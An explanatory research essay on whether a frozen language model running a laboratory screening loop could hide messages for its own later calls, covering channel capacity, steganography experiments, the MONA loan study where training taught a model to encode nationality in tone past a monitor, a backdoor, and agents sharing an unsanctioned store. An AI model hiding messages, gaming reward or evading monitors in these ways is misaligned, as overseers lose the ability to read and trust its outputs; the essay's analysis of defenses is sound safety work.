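Researchers who study artificial agents call this kind of influence empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect. Empowerment is zero when the agent has no influence that it can perceive. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its choice of action conveys zero bits. If one action has a different effect, the capacity rises to one bit, which the agent reaches by using that action half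 the time. Choosing evenly among all 100 actions would convey less than a tenth of a bit.

For a measurement on a continuous scale, noise is what keeps the capacity finite, which is why *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds it to the agent's sensor. Suppose the screening model can predict reaction rates and can spread them three times as widely as the measurement noise. Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise then gives

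$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 3^2) \approx 1.66$$

bits per measurement, or about 160 bits for 96 measurements. But the results cannot reveal more about the model's choice than the choice itself contained. If only 1,000 sets of experiments are acceptable, the results carry at most the same 10 bits as the choice of set, and they add nothing to the total of 1,160 while the settings are also on view.

When laboratory staff clean the record, they can round the settings, sort them or withhold them from the next call to the model. They cannot scrub the measurements in the same way without losing the scientific results, so some of the 10 bits would still reach the model. The surplus digits would be lost because they never reached the dispenser and so could not affect the measurements.

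The model can reliably steer results only where it can predict them. Experiments with high information gain tend to have outcomes that are hard to predict, so a laboratory that requires such experiments probably makes this channel less reliable. Timestamps can carry information in a similar way. If a fast and a slow protocol are equally good, the model's choice between them can store up to one bit in the laboratory's own clock records.

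### How much a plan needs

Weaver imagines a sender who can send only two messages, the full text of the King James Bible or the word "yes". One bit is enough to choose between them if the receiver already has both.

A model's weights can play the part of the receiver's copy. Suppose training has left the model able to follow any of 16 plans, each with 20 stages. The record then has to distinguish 16 × 20 = 320 states, which takes

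$$\log_2 320 \approx 8.3$$

bits. If the laboratory removed 99% of the 1,160 bits, it would leave nearly 12, which is still enough. It would have to remove about 99.3% to get below 8.3. Sorting and rounding alone leave 25 bits, three times what the plan needs.

The model may need to hide fewer than 8.3 bits. If each stage takes one round and the record numbers its rounds, the model can read the stage from the round number and needs to hide only its choice of plan, which takes four bits. If the record keeps everything, the model needs to send those four bits only once in 20 rounds. And if the model can tell from the experiments which plan is under way, as it could in the three-call example, it doesn't need to hide any bits.

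A plan that is *not* in the weights would have to be written out in the record. At 2.4 bits per character, 1,160 bits can hold about 490 characters of English, a short paragraph. Cleaning that removes 99% of those bits leaves room for five letters. The same cleaning could therefore stop a model from passing on a detailed new plan but do little to stop it from recording its progress through one already in the weights. A laboratory cannot tell from the record alone how much cleaning is enough, because that depends on what plans training has put into the weights.

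Moskowitz and Kang met a similar problem in computer security, where engineers judged hidden channels by their capacity per unit of time. They describe a channel that sends its first bit in one clock tick and takes twice as long for each bit after that, so its long-run capacity is zero. Yet it delivers a four-bit message without errors in 15 ticks (1 + 2 + 4 + 8).

Their remedy, the small message criterion, also accounts for the length of the message, the time available and how accurately the message must arrive. For the screening laboratory, the question is whether about eight bits can get through over 20 rounds. A model that gets only one usable bit per round can deliver all eight before the project is half finished. It can also repeat a message in later rounds to make up for errors.

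### The same function at both ends

Successive calls to a frozen model do not have to agree on a code before exchanging hidden messages. Two people usually would, but here the sender and the receiver are the same function. If the weights make the model write differently in different situations, a later call has the same habit and may be able to recognise it.

With a complete log, the later call also has the sender's context, so in principle it can reconstruct the sender's position more exactly than most human correspondents could. For example, a call in round 9 could work out what it would have proposed in round 8 under each possible plan and compare that with the actual proposal.

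Experiments suggest that shared weights help. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, 153 of them by Gemini-3.5-Flash. The instructions gave a general rule for turning a message into symbols but did not explain which pattern in the wording encoded those symbols. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. The other two models did worse partly because they were less skilled and partly because they did not know which patterns to look for. On a separate set of 72 texts by Gemini, explaining the patterns raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

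In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested models that had no agreed code. One copy of a model saw two words, one of them the target, and wrote a description of each. A second copy, with no access to the first, had to pick the target from the descriptions. Each pair was tested twice, with each word as the target once, and counted as a success only if the second copy was right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the seven models scored above 90%, often by marking the target openly. When the instructions ruled out obvious signals, most did much worse, though one did nearly as well as before.

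They then tested models from different families together on 30 word pairs. With obvious signals ruled out, success rates ranged from 40% to 83%. Each model had scored 100% with its own copies, but Shirnin and Kudelya had chosen those 30 word pairs because all three models succeeded on them, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of identical weights. The models were also playing an explicit signalling game, unlike a model in an ordinary laboratory.

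Identical weights also help a defender. In ordinary steganography, the receiver has a key that the inspector lacks. Here, the only receiver is a model reading a record. A laboratory that holds the weights can run an exact copy on the same record as often as it likes, and any message that can influence the next call can also influence the copy.

The copy might not reveal the message if asked, but the defender can watch what it does. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that hidden content gives an advantage to those who can decode it, and that this advantage can show in their decisions even if the text looks normal. In the screening laboratory, staff could replace the surplus digits with random ones, run the copy many times on each version of the record and compare its proposals. A consistent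 difference would mean that digits with no scientific content were affecting the choice of experiments.

That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove there was a message, since language models often react to irrelevant details in a prompt. A negative result applies only to the records that staff have tried, because a message that matters only in round 15 may have no effect in round 9.

A laboratory that rents its model over the internet is in a weaker position, because the provider may update the model without notice, and the laboratory could then no longer test the version that wrote the earlier rounds. After an update, a different model would also read any message the old version had left. A laboratory could change the reader on purpose by alternating rounds between models from different families, but success rates between families are 40% to 83%, so some eight-bit messages would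 probably still get through.

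## Why would a model leave messages for its later calls?

A record with room for 1,160 bits lets a model leave a message but doesn't give it a reason to. People leave notes because they expect to need them. Unless the prompt asks for notes, a frozen model that habitually leaves them must have learned to do so in training, which depends on which results could affect its weights.

The pressure to leave messages is strongest when developers reward a model for results that arrive several rounds after a proposal. It is weaker when they score each call separately and then keep whichever version of the model does best over whole projects. It is weakest when they train on a fixed set of data, so that nothing the model brings about affects its training, though even then it may not vanish.

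### Reward that arrives rounds later

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximise its total reward over a whole task. In a project of $T$ rounds, the proposal in round $i$ gets credit for

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward in round $j$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose developers train the screening model on thousands of simulated projects and reward it only for the best reaction rate in round 20. If a call in round 8 discovers that two ingredients interfere and writes this down, later calls choose better mixtures and the reward goes up. Training then strengthens whatever the model wrote in the successful projects, including that sentence.

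The formula gives credit for anything that later calls use, whether it is an open sentence or a pattern in the surplus digits. Language models can already write and read sentences, so training would probably produce open notes first, and hidden ones mainly where something prevents those.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of delayed reward in small environments built at Google DeepMind. In one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model was writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged.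 Anyone could have read the tests, but the model could still use them to make the reward in the second step easier to earn.

### The loan experiment

A second environment comes closer to a hidden message. The model reads an invented loan application and writes a summary of the relevant facts. In a later call, it sees only that summary and accepts or rejects the application.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, and they built the data so that ignoring it was costly. They labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if it did not, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Income and expenses therefore predict the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and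 a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

compared with 1 for a model that knew it. To get from one to the other, the summary had to carry about one bit.

A monitor, a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read each full summary and rated from 0 to 10 how much it mentioned or hinted at nationality. The summary lost 0.1 points for each point of that rating.

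Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward for decisions rose above 0.4 while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002. The tone of the summaries had come to carry the nationality without alerting the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers switched the nationality on each application and left everything else alone, including the correct label. Performance fell sharply, so nationality was causing the decisions. They trained the model five times with different random seeds. According to Farquhar and colleagues, earlier demonstrations had generally suggested a scheme to the model or used unusual training, and theirs was, to their knowledge, the first in a standard set-up. (The prompt did tell the model that a future decision maker would see only the summary, which is a fairly broad hint that the summary matters.)

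In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and that this limited what it tried. If so, delayed reward explains why the model passed on the information, but its earlier reluctance, rather than the penalty, explains why the message was hidden. A laboratory might therefore get hidden messages even if it never punished open ones.

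To test who could read the summaries, the team also gave them to a frozen copy of Gemini that had not gone through the training. Early on, this copy did nearly as well as the trained model, which suggests that the tone would have swayed any reader. As training continued, the trained model pulled ahead, until the frozen copy earned only about half as much from the same summaries. The summaries had become better suited to the trained model's own later step and worse for an outside reader. In the earlier signalling experiments, it also helped when the writer and reader had identical weights, but here training widened the gap.

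### Scoring each step on its own

The method that gives the paper its name is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each step gets credit for its immediate reward plus an overseer's advance judgement of how useful the step will be later:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The sum excludes anything that happens afterwards. In the loan environment, both kinds of training used the same model, data and monitor. The only change was that the summary's reward no longer included the reward for the decision and depended only on the monitor's score.

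The average settled at about 0.4, roughly the best a model can do without nationality. The penalty was again below 0.002, and switching the nationality made no difference to performance. The second step still learned to use its input well, scoring about twice as high with the neutral summaries as a frozen copy did. Training step by step can therefore teach a model to read records well while giving it no incentive to write anything special into them.

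Farquhar and colleagues prove a matching result about incentives. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling any later state or reward, but an agent trained with their method can gain only by controlling the current ones. They stress that such an agent could still scheme, because the first half of a scheme might happen to earn a high immediate reward, or the model might have learned the habit in earlier training. In a simple grid world where an agent could collect a reward twice by first blocking a camera, agents that began by always doing this unlearned it when trained with their method.

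The most useful finding for a laboratory may be that the problem returned easily. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by whether a frozen model made the correct decision after reading it, nationality soon affected the decisions again, because the model in training had learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen one. The screening laboratory would make the equivalent mistake if it graded the round 8 proposal by how the project turned out, even if another model ran the remaining rounds.

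It is safer for scientists to grade the proposal before anyone runs it. They might approve of a helpful sentence in the rationale, but they have no reason to prefer one set of surplus digits to another. But the model then cannot learn a good strategy that the scientists fail to recognise, which is a drawback for a laboratory that wants surprising experiments. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

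Delayed reward also doesn't always lead to messages. In an experiment left out of the team's main results, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by agreeing who would win each one. During training they tried several ways of signalling their price limits, both open and hidden, but settled on none of them. The researchers attribute this to the complicated learning set-up. Models have to find a workable code during training and then keep using it, and rewarding them for doing so does not ensure either.

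### Choosing among versions by long-run results

Suppose the developers score every round separately, as Farquhar and colleagues advise. They train ten versions of the model, run each through several 20-round projects and release the one whose projects end best. Training never rewards one round for the results of another, but the choice of model still depends on what happens in round 20.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of leak in much simpler systems. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system's outputs change its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity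 and training. An incentive can be present but hidden when the benefit never affects training.

Their simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step. Let the first number's variance be $\sigma^2$ and the second's be 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + 1$ per step. One that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an error of about

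$$0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25,$$

so manipulating the task pays whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce that step's error, does not learn to manipulate the task. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to manipulate the task has a low error when the learners are compared, so the procedure copies it. Adding this outer loop could produce a lot of manipulation even though the measure of error had not changed.

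The other small test is closer to leaving a note. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step. An agent trained only on the current reward should never cooperate. Some did under population-based training, and so did some agents trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though $\gamma$ was zero. Setting $\gamma$ to zero therefore does not guarantee a short-sighted learner, and a laboratory that relies on scoring by round would need to check that its algorithm behaves as intended.

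Choosing once among $K$ versions of a model can multiply the probability of getting one with a particular habit by at most $K$. If one version in 1,000 has a habit of leaving useful messages, the chance that the best of ten has it is at most 1%, even if a version with the habit always beats those without it. Repeated selection can compound this effect. In a population of 100, a single learner whose habit keeps it in the top fifth grows to about 2, 4, 8 and then 16 learners over four rounds of copying. Developers who choose once between finished models therefore have much less to worry about than those who copy, retrain and select many times.

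Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its manipulation. It worked in both small tests but not in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had caused earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The screening laboratory could try something similar by giving each project to a different version of the model every round, so that no version earns credit from its own earlier notes.

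Later work has applied the same concern to the design of language models and predictors. Farquhar and colleagues showed with a language model that outcomes can leak back into training through the grading of a single step. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues ruled out choosing among checkpoints (versions saved during training) by errors measured after deployment, and allowed only measurements on the fixed dataset. This rule is harder to follow than it looks, since most engineers would naturally keep the version that works best in practice. Neither group tested what happens when developers select language models by the results of long projects, so the size of the effect there is still unknown.

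### Training on fixed data

Consequence invariance forbids such choices. Under this requirement from Bengio and colleagues, nothing in the training objective, update rule or choice of checkpoint may reward or rank a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training may penalise it for misjudging the chance of a fire, but not for giving an answer that causes one.

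They also give a mathematical version based on symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. A Predictor $Q$ is invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

A Predictor with this symmetry does not favour one future over another that differs only by such a rearrangement. The ideal Predictor has it, but a half-trained one probably won't, because its errors favour some futures over others. The paper therefore imposes the symmetry on the training process instead. If someone relabelled the futures before an update, the probabilities of the possible new Predictors would be the same apart from the relabelling.

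In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences which. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so accuracy does not determine which one to publish. A Predictor with a hidden aim could use this freedom to move the counter to +10 and keep it there. That would require pushing upwards at both +5 and −5. Invariance rules this out because +5 and −5 are mirror images, so an upward push at one requires an equal downward push at the other. But a Predictor could still steer the counter to zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

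The protection therefore depends on how symmetric the problem is, and few laboratory outcomes are exact mirror images of each other. Bengio and colleagues concede that the symmetry is hard to test from a Predictor's behaviour and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the plain-language ban.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a harmful Predictor by chance, and the paper's main theorem limits how likely this is. It begins with a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. The Predictor works behind a guardrail, which uses the Predictor's own estimates to withhold answers that would make $H$ too much more likely. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

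$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped into narrow bands by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average of these fractions, so it has the same bound. For example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

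The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

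$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Errors in one network are not independent, because a single bad rule in the weights could cause all 10,000. If one Predictor in a million in some band had such a rule, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a million, which is small but far larger than $10^{-20{,}000}$. They describe a related problem in the paper's appendix, which is that the rarity can disappear if harmful changes to a Predictor tend to barely affect its loss.

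Hidden messages can be changes of that sort. If the right probability is 0.7312 and a Predictor reports 0.7318, its expected log loss, a standard measure of error, rises by less than two parts in a million. Changing the last digits of a probability therefore affects the loss almost as little as changing the digits that the dispenser ignores. A Predictor that leaves messages would be dangerous in the paper's sense only if it also underestimated harm when the guardrail consulted it, and training penalises those errors too.

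The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on consequence invariance. Without a signal that points towards harm, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger were accidentally linked to something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size. Bengio and colleagues expect such links to be weak but do not prove it. In practice, no one can directly compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$. Finding many dangerous Predictors at similar levels of loss would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

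The argument also requires that nobody choose the prior or the data to steer what happens after deployment. The guardrail must be good enough that even a perfect Predictor behind it would be safe over a whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm. The paper excludes misuse, honest mistakes, agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors.

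Where training starts also matters. The proposed Predictor does not begin as a pretrained language model. A laboratory that starts from a pretrained model cannot rely on an estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ for random networks, because its model already has habits learned from human writing, which probably include leaving notes.

### Could the habit arise unprompted?

Salem and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model might start to use its outputs as memory without being prompted or trained to. They call this organic implicit memory. In the iterative work they have in mind, such as revising a document over many sessions, a compact trace of state could help the model stay consistent, avoid working out the same thing twice and keep to long-term constraints. They do not claim that current models do this. To find out what it would take, they propose training simple models on tasks that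 require passing information between interactions.

This argument does not explain how the model would learn to write notes, because its weights are frozen after deployment and a note that helps in round 9 does not change them. The model would learn the habit only if training gave it credit for writing notes. The loan experiment shows that delayed reward can teach this without anyone specifying a code, which supports part of the hypothesis. But that experiment had only two steps, and the researchers had made one particular bit very valuable.

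Even without any reward for leaving notes, a model that is good at planning might work out from its prompt that a later call will read its output, and leave something for that call as a person would. Salem and colleagues suggest something like this when they list growing self-awareness among the conditions that could lead to organic memory.

Bengio and colleagues address a similar worry about their own Predictor. Training might produce an inner optimiser, which is a goal-seeking process inside the network that nobody designed. They reply that a harmful plan needs a coordinated pattern of errors, whatever causes the errors, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss and no training signal favours them.

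This reply depends on a count of harmful patterns among randomly initialised Predictors, whereas Salem and colleagues' worry depends on memory being useful and on training or reasoning leading the model to use it. The reply's bound also covers only dangerous Predictors, so Predictors that leave themselves harmless notes could still be common. For a laboratory using today's language models, which are usually trained through both imitation of human text and reinforcement learning, the worry is the better guide. It is much weaker for a Predictor trained exactly as Bengio and colleagues specify, because no reward for useful notes can affect its weights.

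A model could still pick up the habit by imitation. Salem and colleagues speculate that if text with hidden encodings became common, later models might learn the encodings from their training data. Open notes are a more ordinary case, since a model trained to continue laboratory notebooks will write reminders because scientists do. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by labelling most text as written by a particular person, so that the Predictor learns that people leave notes without adopting the practice. They describe what the labelling must achieve but have not yet given a complete method for it.

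### Putting the Predictor in a loop

The bound does not depend on statelessness. In the 2026 paper, statelessness provides extra protection, but a laboratory loop removes much of it. Without a record, each call would have to make its part of a coordinated set of errors without knowing what the other calls had done, so the pattern in the weights would have to work whatever they did. A record lets a call in round 12 see what the laboratory accepted in round 11 and respond to it.

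The loop also makes it easy to break the training rules by accident. A Predictor gains nothing in its current training run from data it will help create for a later one. But if the laboratory retrains after every project and keeps the new version only if the next project goes better, it is selecting models by their long-run results, even though each training run used fixed data.

The generator that chooses experiments in the full Scientist AI proposal needs the same care. If its training score is the information gain that the current theories predict for an experiment, the score doesn't depend on later rounds. But if it is scored on how much the laboratory has learned by round 20, the reward is delayed again, and training can reinforce anything the generator wrote in earlier rounds, including digits that the dispenser ignored.

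## What have language models been shown to do?

Training could teach a model to leave messages for its later calls, but only if the model can write and read them reliably. Researchers have mostly tested this skill by prompting models to use it. Good models usually store and recover a few bits when the prompt explains how, but success varies widely between models when the prompt leaves the method open. There is much less evidence about what models do when nobody asks them to leave messages.

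### Passing on an eight-bit state

In the most direct test, Salem and colleagues chose eight facts that a user's message might mention and assigned one bit to each. The model had to answer the message, set the bit for every fact it recognised, keep any bits already set in the input, and put the resulting state into its reply. It stored the state in invisible characters.

A reply counted as an exact match only if all eight bits were right. For inputs that already carried a state, the rates were:

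| Model | Source of the habit | All eight bits right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Prompt | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Prompt | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Prompt | 81.1% |
| Six small open models | Fine-tuning | 88.6–90.8% |

Reasoning here means text the model writes for itself before it replies. Salem and colleagues suspect it helps because the model can check for each fact and update the state before writing its answer, but they could not confirm this because they could not see GPT-5.2's reasoning.

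The fine-tuned models were tiny by current standards, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and even the smallest scored 89.2%. The test examples were new but came from the same artificial dataset as the training examples, so the scores may overstate the models' ability. Still, a model evidently doesn't need to be large to learn this habit, and learning it changed performance on ordinary requests by less than 1%.

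Most of GPT-5.2's remaining errors at high reasoning were probably in recognising the facts rather than copying the state. The model got 5.1% of bits wrong when the input carried no state and 3.0% wrong when it carried a random state. About half the bits in a random state are already set, and a set bit stays set whatever the model recognises, so recognition errors should affect only the other half and account for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points. Without reasoning, the model got 17.5% of bits wrong, and recognition errors explain only about half of that. A reasoning model that only had to repeat an old message might therefore do better than 81.1%.

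Each trial tested a single hand-over, and the researchers supplied the earlier state themselves. A plan in the screening laboratory would have to last through 19 hand-overs, but the laboratory keeps every round in the record, so a call in round 20 could read the original message from round 1 directly. If the laboratory showed the model only the latest round, the model would have to recopy its state every time. Assuming independent errors, an 81.1% success rate per hand-over would then leave about a 2% chance of reaching round 20 with no mistakes, and a 90.8% rate would leave about a 16% chance.

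Salem and colleagues also tried encoding the state in what the reply talked about. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning had to recognise the facts, update the state and write a suitable reply, and it got everything right only 18% of the time. When the researchers supplied the eight finished bits and asked only for the text, 98% of 100 replies were correct. The model could therefore express the bits through content, but it struggled to do so while also working out what they should be.

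The team built a backdoor on top of the invisible-character version. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and this one activated once the necessary evidence had accumulated over several interactions.

In all of these tests, Salem and colleagues taught the model the scheme, either by spelling it out in a prompt or by training on examples. They do not claim that any current model does this on its own. The success rates measure how well a model can carry out such a scheme once it has one, not how often a model would adopt one.

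### Hiding messages in ordinary prose

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether leading models can hide information in text that has to read normally. According to Salem and colleagues, the models could not reliably hide even short messages without detection under standard conditions, but they could pass concealed information if they had a scratchpad or a ready-made scheme.

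Accounts of that study differ on whether the models could also reason in code, meaning work through a problem in hidden form. Salem and colleagues say the models could, given the same help. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, describes the study as evidence against this ability, at least for finding a path through a simple maze.

Karpov's own tests measure writing a hidden message separately from working out its content. In the first test, 34 models had to answer an everyday question while hiding a given sequence of digits in the wording, using a code from the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on short sequences, getting the whole sequence right in 54% of trials with four digits and the same share with eight. It never succeeded with 16 digits, where the best score for any model was 4%. A monitoring model seldom noticed the messages.

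These sequences held less information than their length suggests, because they were arithmetic progressions such as 12, 15, 18, 21. There are only 1,305 rising progressions of four two-digit numbers, so choosing one conveys about 10 bits, compared with 27 bits for eight freely chosen digits. When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 got all eight right in every trial, but there are only three such rising sequences (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9). The task is a fair test of writing, since the model still had to write each digit correctly, but a weaker test of how much information a model can send.

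Ten bits is still more than the 8.3 that the screening model would need to record its place among 16 plans of 20 stages. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy for individual numbers rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. But some newer OpenAI models scored below the older GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often, so a low score does not always mean that a model lacks the ability.

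In the second test, five models had to solve a puzzle in hidden text while openly answering an unrelated question. Karpov counted a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same puzzle both when it answered at once and when it first wrote 400 full stops. No combination of model and puzzle type succeeded more than 11% of the time, and most never succeeded. Writing the full stops, which can hold no reasoning, helped at least as much as writing the hidden text.

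That seems only partly reassuring for the laboratory, where the most useful message would be a conclusion the model had just worked out. Karpov switched off private reasoning, so the models had to do all their work in the visible text. A laboratory would normally leave it on, and the model could then find its conclusion first and hide it afterwards. This may make a large difference, since reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 31.2% to as much as 81.1% in Salem and colleagues' results.

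Success rates in this field also depend on how researchers check for a message. Tailor and colleagues asked Gemini-3.5-Flash to hide messages as ones and zeros, and their checking program looked for literal ones and zeros in the text. It found none, yet Gemini recovered 331 of 400 messages from its own texts. The researchers then examined the texts and added six checks. These found messages in 706 of 7,200 texts from the study's three models, hidden in patterns of wording that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of those 706 texts. The added checks found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

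Scoring by whether the reader gets the right answer misses some messages, as described earlier, but it may also count guesses as successes. In 294 of the 2,400 texts where the instructions fixed the position of every letter, the reader returned the right phrase even though the letters were not all in place. In some of these cases, the reader may have relied more on guessing English than on reading a code. A laboratory that estimated its exposure from a single published success rate could therefore put it too high or too low.

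### Signalling without an agreed code

Most of these tests gave the model a code, or at least a rule for making one, but Shirnin and Kudelya gave it neither in the word game described earlier.

With obvious signals ruled out, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 96.3% of the 300 word pairs, and on 91.7% after a checking model rejected descriptions that broke the rule. Before this filter, the other six models scored between 8.7% and 65%, while guessing would score 25%. Most models did about equally well on concrete, abstract and nearly synonymous pairs, so success seems to depend mainly on the model.

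Low scores in this game can also mean that a model ran out of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 98.3% to 24% when it could no longer use obvious signals, largely because it kept reconsidering how to hide the signal until it reached the 2,500-token limit. With a higher limit, it might have done much better.

Each round of the game conveys at most one bit, so a model would need at least eight rounds to pass on an eight-bit state. The bigger limitation is that the reader knew there was a signal to find and which two answers it could point to. Shirnin and Kudelya warn against assuming the same thing happens when models summarise documents or write code.

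Models can also develop a code as they communicate. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models with fixed weights no code and only success or failure as feedback. Over repeated rounds, some pairs began to communicate information, but the reader needed its history of earlier rounds to understand the messages.

This matters for the earlier point that frozen weights prevent a model from learning a habit during a project. The model can still learn from examples in its prompt, and a growing laboratory record supplies more of them every round. Deleting old rounds might therefore remove both a message and the examples a model needs to interpret it. The comparison isn't exact, because Dineen and colleagues' writer had information that the reader lacked. In a laboratory with a complete record, the later call can see everything the earlier call saw, so it has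 less to learn from a message.

### Behaviour without a request for messages

There is far less evidence about what models would do than about what they can do. One useful result comes from a study with another purpose, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as hosts of the word-guessing game. The host picks a secret word and tells the player which guessed letters it contains. Between turns, the software discards the model's private reasoning, so on the next turn the model can see the public conversation but not the word.

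After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether a given word was the secret, using five candidates that fitted all the clues, including the revealed word. A model passed only if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest, and had not given the word away earlier. The researchers also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

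Four open-weight models passed between 2% and 26% of runs across the two games. With a private notebook that carried over between turns, most scores rose sharply, and the largest model, Qwen3-235B, reached 100% at hangman. The models could therefore play hangman if they had somewhere to keep the word.

The model could also have kept its chosen word in a hidden message, wording its replies so that its next call could identify the word but the player could not. The low scores suggest that these models did not do this, or did it badly, even though it would have helped them win. That inference goes beyond what Baldelli and colleagues conclude. It is also uncertain, because the models may not have known that their reasoning would vanish, in which case they had no reason to leave themselves a reminder. These models were also less capable than the best ones now available.

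Open notes have a clearer effect. In experiments for *The Memory Trap* (2026), models wrote notes about harmless interactions and read them in later sessions. Every model took more unsafe actions with its notes than with no memory. With notes, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from about 5% for Claude Fable 5 to about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In many notes, the models recorded an instruction from one situation as a standing rule. When fewer of Sonnet 4.6's notes contained such rules, its rate fell to 53%.

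The rationale in the screening laboratory could cause the same problem. Suppose the model writes "keep additive C below 5 units" in round 3 because the current batch clogs the dispenser above that level. If the sentence doesn't mention the batch, later calls may keep following it after the laboratory has replaced the additive. Anyone could read the sentence, but they couldn't tell from it that the reason for the limit no longer applied.

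METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another shared information through an unsanctioned common store. This is evidence that agents will use an external store when they find one. But these agents were long-running and wrote readable messages, so the incident is not evidence that a memoryless model will hide anything in its outputs.

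*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a model prompted to be obsessed with cats, for example, generated sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats. People sometimes cite this effect, called subliminal learning, as evidence of hidden messages between models, but it worked by changing the second model's weights. Reading a record does not change a frozen model's weights, though the effect could occur in a laboratory that retrains its model on old records between projects.

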